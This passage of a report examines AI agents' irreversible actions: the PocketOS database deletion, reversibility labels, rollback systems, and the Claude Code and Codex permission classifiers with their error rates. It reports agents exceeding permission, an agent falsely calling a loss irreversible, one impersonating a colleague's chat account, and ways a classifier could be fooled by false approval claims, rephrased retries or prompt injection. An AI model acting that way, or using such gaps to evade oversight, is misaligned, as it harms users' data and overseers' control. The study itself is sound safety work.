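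After the deletion, the PocketOS agent also wrongly called it irreversible. Beforehand, by its own account, it had made the opposite mistake of assuming that the command could harm only a test system. Underestimating the danger leads an agent to act, but wrongly reporting that data is lost can also do damage, because an owner who believes the report may stop looking for the data or overwrite what is left.

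Neither agent could have worked out the answer from the command alone, because the effect of the same Railway command changed within three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What followed a "volumeDelete" command |
|---|---|
| 13 April | A customer deleted the wrong production volume, and a Railway employee called the deletion immediate and permanent |
| 24 April | PocketOS lost its database, and Railway recovered it about two days later |
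| By 1 May | Customers could cancel the deletion themselves for 48 hours |

In the first case, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked whether Railway had any copy of the data. The thread records no recovery. If the disaster backups cover every customer, this data may also have been recoverable, and the employee may not have known that.

Reading the documentation would not have settled the question either. In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described the deletion as permanent, more than three months after the company introduced the delay. Any rating of how reversible an action is therefore has to refer to a particular system at a particular time. The owner can check more reliably whether a deletion is reversible by deleting a test database and trying to restore it before giving an agent access to the real one.

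### What incident reports cannot show

One well-documented case shows that a single API call could delete a production database, but we can't tell from it how often agents do this. Calculating the rate would require knowing the number of sessions in which an agent could reach a production database, which nobody has published. Anthropic's estimate of the share of actions that are irreversible can't be used instead, because most irreversible actions are intended.

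The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while antjanlaban's loss 11 days earlier left little more than a support thread. Companies have reason to keep such losses quiet, and an agent's mistake that somebody undoes in a minute rarely makes the news. Cases with a striking confession also get more publicity. The AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS is based on three reports, but the number of reports about one event doesn't show how common such events are.

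Early reports can also remain uncorrected after the facts change. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss" although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who used such entries to count lost databases would include one that was recovered. Leib's article reports the recovery but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

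These reports also can't show that a person would have done better. antjanlaban describes personally deleting the wrong volume, also while trying to fix a technical fault. Finding out whether agents make this mistake more often than people do would require comparing them on similar tasks with similar access.

Railway could now collect better evidence by counting how many API deletions customers cancel within 48 hours. But this count would not isolate agents' mistakes, because API requests from an agent using an ordinary token look the same as those from a script that a person wrote.

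## Labelling and undoing the actions of software agents

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not tell from the command whether anyone could undo the deletion. If someone labels an agent's commands in advance, an action gate can let the harmless ones through and hold the irreversible ones for a person. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes such labels for tools that agents reach through MCP, the standard for linking models to tools.

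### Five levels of reversibility

| Class | Meaning | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Viewing changes in Git | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recoverable only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
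| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Act only if a person explicitly authorises it |

Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler program. It prompts a person for approval before any action in class R2 or above and leaves other actions to the agent's usual permissions.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the complete earlier state.
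- The agent can write that state back with the permissions it already has.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

When PocketOS lost its database, a copy existed, but the company needed Railway's staff to restore it. The deletion was therefore R3 at best.

The class can depend on how the agent uses a tool. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something, so beginning with SELECT isn't enough to class a query as R0. The program treats any unrecognized tool as R4. A company can lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy of the file first. If the copy fails, the original class applies.

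### How far people agree on the labels

With help from an AI, Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, on a scale from R0 (changes nothing) to R4 (irreversible). They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible.

Developers can already attach hints to an MCP tool, stating whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools and compared the results with their own ratings. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Under the hints, 20 tools would have run without approval even though the registry, the list of ratings, would hold them. Ten of those carried a read-only hint, although the registry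 puts them in R4. No combination of hints produces R2, because the hints don't cover compensation.

A difference between the two doesn't show which is right. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

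The sample also contained a much larger share of tools from the rare classes than the registry does. Weighted by the size of each class, agreement would be about 74%. That figure still overstates how reliable the labels would be for an action gate, because disagreement is highest where it most affects which tools need approval. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. The other 30 tools would run without approval under the registry but need it under Sufi's ratings. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an outsider seeing the change, for example when an edit automatically notifies someone.

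*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that avoids fixed labels. For each proposed action, the system searches for later actions that would reverse it and calculates a score. An exact inverse gets the full score, compensation scores lower the more it leaves unrepaired, and an outside side effect scores zero. If an action is reversible only under some condition, such as a cancellation deadline, the system checks whether the condition holds at that moment. This method suits commands like Railway's, whose reversibility changed within weeks, but someone still has to tell the system which actions reverse which.

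### What the labels would have changed

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of the 47 the researchers could identify the action responsible. They counted how many of these 29 actions each policy would have held for approval, and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs.

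| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web reading as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Under an extra rule called the session guard, any action that could send data out becomes R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Reading a web page counts as such an action because the requested address can carry information, such as a stolen password at the end of a link.

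All 11 additional catches depend on this treatment of web reading. Without it, the five classes held the same number of attack actions as asking before every write, and needed four fewer approval requests across 1,209 runs. The useful finding is therefore that reading the web can leak data, and a much simpler gate could account for that too.

The classes should help most when files are saved beforehand, because the agent can then edit without asking. In the harmless runs, this removed only one approval request, but agents that mostly edit private files might benefit more. The replay can't show what an agent would have done after a person refused, since the recorded run continues regardless.

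### When undoing an edit erases a colleague's work

If an agent makes a mistake in a shared document and a colleague then improves another paragraph, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the improvement. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the earlier copy erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one.

A more careful program restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It protected the colleague's work in all eight cases but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, a person had to decide.

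The same problem can be harder to see in a database. If an agent creates a table and a colleague then adds a row, deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but destroys the colleague's row. A test that only checks whether the database matches its earlier state would count this as a perfect recovery. In Git, if a colleague commits after the agent does, undoing the latest commit removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's.

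An undo option therefore loses value as other people build on the result. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox could restore the text but Safari could not, so no single label for "close tab" is right for all three browsers.

### A correction that arrives halfway through a task

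An overseer doesn't always want to cancel everything. Sometimes the user changes their mind while the agent is working, and the question is how much of the work can stay. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes to answer it:

- **I (idempotent)**: the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **R (reversible)**: another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
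- **K (compensable)**: no exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **X (irreversible)**: compensation is impossible or too expensive, as with a settled payment.

They put a sent email in K, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to an outsider in R4, and Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions also included emails to customers. Either classification can be right, depending on the email, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time but not a leaked password. A single label on the email tool can't distinguish these cases, so the gate would have to check the content of each message.

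The cost of accepting a correction is

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work.

Zhai and colleagues' rule is to find the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request, return to the point just before it, and continue from there. In the invented trace below, the user asks after step 6 for an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner.

| Step | Action | Class | Compatible with a barbecue? |
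|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up caterers | I | Yes |
| 2 | Draft a programme for an indoor dinner | R | No |
| 3 | Email the guests the date | K | Yes |
| 4 | Order a three-course dinner | K | No |
| 5 | Book a taxi for the speaker | K | Yes |
| 6 | Draft a seating plan | R | No |

The earliest conflicting K or X action is step 4, so the agent keeps steps 1 to 3 and undoes the rest. Suppose that changing the catering order costs €50, cancelling the taxi costs €10, deleting a draft is free, and each discarded step wastes €1 of computing. The correction costs 50 + 10 + 3 = €63. Starting over would discard six steps and require a second email to the guests. If we value the confusion caused by that email at €5, the total is 50 + 10 + 5 + 6 = €71.

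Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule gives the lowest cost, assuming that going back further never costs less and that only K and X actions determine how far back the agent has to go. But the proof compares only the points the agent could return to. In the trace, the agent cancels a taxi that the speaker still needs and then has to book another. Repairing just the order and the seating plan would cost 50 + 2 = €52. The agent also keeps the draft programme for an indoor dinner, because the rule does not count conflicts in reversible actions, so the agent has to notice by itself that the draft is out of date.

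### What the proof and the experiment establish

The paper's main proposition is that a conflicting K action makes some cost unavoidable, and that a conflicting X action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request fully. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since Zhai and colleagues define K actions as those without an exact inverse and give every compensation a cost above zero. The proposition doesn't determine which class a real action belongs to, and the disagreement over the registry suggests that classifying actions is the harder part.

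Improving an agent's planning won't let it recall a sent email, but a developer can add a cancellation function to a tool or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task. Reinforcement-learning researchers have also tried to prevent irreversible actions through training. As Waghmare and Sufi recount, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) taught agents reset policies that help them avoid states they can't reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised agents for reducing the range of states they could still reach.

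*Revisable by Design* makes a second, less convincing claim, that a trace of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. Here ρ, the reversibility ratio, is the share of the available tools that are in class I or R. The claim holds only if the agent uses its other tools at least in proportion to their number. In the paper's own event-planning scenario, the first K action comes at step 9 of 15, so at most seven steps have unavoidable costs. With ρ = 0.25, the formula predicts at least 11. An agent with nine reading tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.9 even if it only sends emails. Counting how often an agent uses each tool would give a better estimate.

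The researchers tested their rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, which used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. A separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Discarded steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the correction from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Starting again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
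| Returning to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Carrying on with the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignoring the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as restarting and discarded far fewer steps. However, the correction always came immediately after the first K or X action and contradicted it, so the earliest conflict was the step the agent had just taken, and the rule could hardly discard more than one. In simulations without a real language model, where the correction came after all the costly actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps and restarting discarded 7.67. Restarting therefore discarded about 3.7 times as many steps, compared with fifteen times as many in the main experiment.

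The rule discarded fewer steps than a restart but used 17% more tokens. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, compared with 2.08 for ignoring the correction and 2.48 for starting again. A small model may have difficulty continuing a half-finished task. For an overseer, the better argument for the rule is that it took fewer actions to undo effects in the outside world, at 0.78 per run instead of 3.44.

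### Compensating actions and held messages

When an agent has to abandon a task, software can restore a snapshot, run compensating actions or cancel effects it has not yet released. A snapshot is a saved copy of files or data, and restoring it can't undo anything outside the system that saved it.

The idea of compensating actions comes from databases. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas in 1987, and *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises them as defining compensating actions for long-lived transactions. For example, if the third step of a holiday booking fails, the software cancels the second step and then the first. This extends Gray's example of correcting an underpayment with another payment. SagaLLM applies the idea to agents but relies partly on prompting a language model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this reliance because the model can hallucinate.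 A wrong compensating action could add a second mistake to the first.

Compensation can't prevent an email from going out. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore handles each step of a task according to its class. In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to become final. Meanwhile, the agent receives a notice that the email is queued.

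To test this, the researchers set up 500 tasks that failed or became invalid for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a tool error. They counted how many emails went out anyway.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the wrong label for email | 300 |

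Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks, so Atomix's result didn't come from blocking everything. Two older methods also let through none of the emails that should have been held, but they needed more code for each tool. A single wrong label let through 60% of the emails that Atomix should have held (last row), which is the most important result for anyone relying on a registry.

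Gmail's Undo Send also holds messages, but it releases them when the time runs out, whether or not anyone has checked them. Atomix holds them until the task reaches a valid end. This is safer, but it doesn't suit every task. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can continue has to send the question before the task ends. And if a task ends with two emails, the first may go out before the second fails, in which case Atomix can only record and report what happened.

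*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the task as a whole. The system makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. In one example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and stop it before release.

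Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks with risks of this kind. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the tasks suited a system that follows connections between steps. When a person had to approve each task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

In Cordon's rollback tests, Git's restore command typically left 73 differences in the files after a failed step, because Git ignores files that nobody has told it to track. The task could not continue correctly in any of the 15 trials, which covered five different failures. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the trials but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon left no differences, and the task continued in all 15 trials after a rollback that typically took about 4 milliseconds. Cordon can undo only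 changes that pass through it, so an unsupported plug-in could still alter something that Cordon can't restore.

### Letting the agent rewind

Rollback can also help an agent finish its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the files and the agent's conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the note.

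In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. An agent with no way to rewind could not recreate them exactly. Another restarted from the beginning after each failure, which erased its repairs, and did not complete the task in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and completed the task.

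Rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 engineering tasks that the researchers assembled. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, rewinding raised the rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to other work, because many of the researchers' tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. In both sets, a checking program also told the agent when its work had failed. An agent doing office work might not find that out until much later.

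Restoring only part of the agent's situation can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, the agent had no record of changes that were still there, and success on their own tasks fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. Success also fell, to 51.2%, without the note, presumably because the agent repeated its mistake.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, refine the note. An agent that remembers finding a key before the rollback may wrongly assume it still has the key. Their system keeps the record of where the key was but drops the claim that the agent has it. A separate reviewer also checks for problems at intervals, in case the agent doesn't detect that it is stuck. The method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives.

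### Where rollback stops helping

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo a network request or a change in another company's system, although it avoids repeating those made before the chosen restore point. Other systems are worse at preventing such repeats. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

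In one reported example of a change outside the agent's own state, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would let it try again, but the account would keep its new name.

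Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. The figures depend on one model's judgement of what would have happened, but they are consistent with AgentRewind's poor results without the note. An overseer who rolls an agent back usually has to change its instructions or plan as well.

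Rollback is also uncommon in research on agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 27 offered any way to roll back decisions affected by bad stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after such corruption or what resources it required. The survey is not a complete count of the field, but it included a specific search for work on rollback and related controls, so it is unlikely to have missed a large body of it. If an agent saved a wrong bank account number and used it for a month of invoices, restoring yesterday's files would neither correct the record nor trace every affected payment, and both would be necessary.

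## The coding agent that asks permission before it acts

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before changing a file or running a command. The prompt gave protection only if the user read it. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

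Users who were tired of the prompts had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. Or they could start Claude Code with an option that skipped all permission checks and left them with no protection.

In March, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code, in which a second model, the classifier, makes most of the permission decisions for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in this mode from 14 August. By 2 December, the latest versions used it by default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can still switch back to approving actions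 themselves.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Many actions skip the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit most files in the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review the edits later through version control. In the Cordon experiments, however, Git could not restore files that nobody had told it to track, so an unchecked edit to such a file could destroy work.

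Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands, such as running the project's tests. Auto mode keeps narrow rules like this but suspends those that would let the agent run arbitrary code. A rule that allows every Python script, for example, would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. In March it had more than twenty default rules that block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logging and overwriting the history of shared code. It also checks each action against the user's request. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

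One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles how the PocketOS incident began a month later. In it, an agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, which the classifier should block because the tokens may be meant for a different task. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so this classifier did not check its actions. In Claude Code, the classifier could probably still have blocked the deletion command if it had missed the search.

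### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The drone's safety monitor similarly paired a fast stage with a slow one, but the coding agent's flagged commands wait for the slow answer.

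The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. An agent might falsely write that the user had approved a deletion, and the classifier might believe it. The results could contain a prompt injection, and the classifier rarely needs them. If a web page tells the agent to send out a file of passwords, the classifier can recognise that the user never asked for this without reading the page.

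Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it, because the results are withheld from it. Anthropic has since filled some gaps like this. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes in Git, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the classifier. The classifier also blocks commands that delete a whole folder if the folder's name appears only in earlier results.

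The agent itself still reads web pages and files, so a separate program scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier also checks each task the agent hands to a sub-agent before the sub-agent starts. The sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in that instruction would then look authorised.

### What follows a block

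When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. A needless block therefore usually means just one retry. Alarms that cause so little extra work are worthwhile even if few of them are genuine, by the calculation in the section on humanoids.

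In March, Claude Code ended a run if it reached the limit with no user present to ask. By September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it refused the action but let the agent continue. This prevents one misjudged command from ruining a night's work, but it also removes an external stop for an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions.

Users can add limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to keep the agent from uploading code. The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. However, it rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the instruction, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any limit that must hold.

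### Error rates of the two stages

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user had allowed ("overeager" actions), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negative rate, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
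| False negative rate, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous. The two stages together miss 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous actions and block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones. They also block about eight dangerous actions, so roughly one block in six is justified. The fast stage alone would miss only 0.7 dangerous actions but would block 849 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage therefore avoids about 800 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action.

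The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to only about nine misses. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in the example. Somebody also noticed each of the 52 actions, because an employee refused it or a later review flagged it. Actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

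Retries could also raise the risk. If a dangerous action had a 17% chance of getting through each time, at least one of three independent attempts would get through in 43% of cases. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the classifier would probably flag the same feature each time, but an agent that rephrases a command gets another chance.

The classifier has improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code and its surroundings, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% is not comparable with the 17% for overeager actions.

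### Testing people against the classifier

Whether a gate that misses 17% of overeager actions is good enough depends on how many a person would miss. In a study for Anthropic, a research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

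The testers refused the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Checking commands with both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check adds little if the person making it rarely refuses anything.

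The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. Crane would presumably have looked more carefully at a command that deleted his company's database. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than overeager actions, because they did not follow from the user's request and were less likely to resemble something the user had agreed to.

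Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, given the gap between 13.6% and 89%, real developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier, though some probably are. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

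### Approval and harm in everyday use

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, a higher share than in March. That rate alone does not show that they were careless, because if only 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic thinks this shows that people examine plans more closely than single commands. This seems plausible, since a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and appears once, while a command can be a line of code that interrupts other work. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different solution, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they recognise danger.

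Users' settings are better evidence that they wanted to avoid the prompts. In June, almost half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without the classifier, these users would often have run the agent with no checks.

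Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

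This comparison is weaker than it looks because the flagged sessions were not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. These counts are invented, and the true ones could equally favour auto mode.

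The tasks may also have differed, since Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The sessions came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The field data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show that switching a given user to auto mode would reduce harm.

### OpenAI's gate at the edge of a sandbox

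Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a classifier-like gate with a sandbox. By default, the operating system typically confines the agent to its current project folder and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent must ask before it goes beyond these limits. If Auto-review is on, a separate reviewing agent answers these requests in place of the user, but the limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

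Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and three reached the user. Users therefore had to stop about 200 times less often than if they had answered every request themselves. These figures measure how much work the reviewer saves users, but not how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

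Codex and Claude Code differ mainly in how they let an action through without review. Codex relies on a sandbox, which restricts a command regardless of its content. If a harmless-looking script tries to send data to a stranger, the sandbox blocks the connection even though nobody has understood the script. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but auto mode does not require one, so the classifier has to predict what each shell command would do. A sandbox does not prevent damage within its limits, so an agent with permission to write to the project folder can still ruin the files in it.

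Both companies let the user's wishes influence the decision. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. This is sensible, because many risky actions are what the user wants, but the reviewer must then answer the same question about consent that Anthropic's classifier often gets wrong.

In July, a company called Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic with 72 scenarios in which someone had planted malicious instructions. It ran each scenario ten times.

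| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | Attacks that succeeded with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better overall, but almost entirely because its models resisted the attacks without the gate's help. OpenAI's gate prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Anthropic's gate had hardly any left to prevent. The test is therefore weak evidence of which gate is better. Anthropic also paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results appeared.

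### How experienced users supervise an agent

Before auto mode existed, many experienced users had already stopped approving each action, but they interrupted the agent more often than new users did. Anthropic explains in its February study that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

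Other explanations are less favourable. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users "don't intervene much more often" although they give the agent much more freedom. They leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

When a Claude model classified 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. A rising interruption rate therefore shows that people are following the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

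The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when an agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it acts on a wrong guess without asking, as the agent at PocketOS apparently did.

Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by other agents that use its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The model used to classify the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. Complex tasks probably have more steps to approve, which makes each one harder to check, and mistakes in these tasks may also be the hardest to notice.

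A gate could ask fewer questions by asking a person only before irreversible actions. At the estimated rate of 0.8%, it would ask about 80 times in 10,000 actions. Most of those actions would be intentional, but the person would have more time for each question than if there were thousands. The gate would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and people often disagreed about which actions were irreversible in the labelling attempts described in the previous section.

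### Whether fewer questions keep people involved

Anthropic argues in the February study that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they run with fewer pauses, but the practical argument is strong. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

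Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant approval prompts wear people out, but they argue that merely reducing the human role makes the problem worse. People lose the skill to judge a task when they stop doing it, and they don't know enough to intervene if they haven't followed the agent's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets for the rare occasions when it fails. Standby drivers in automated cars have the same difficulty.

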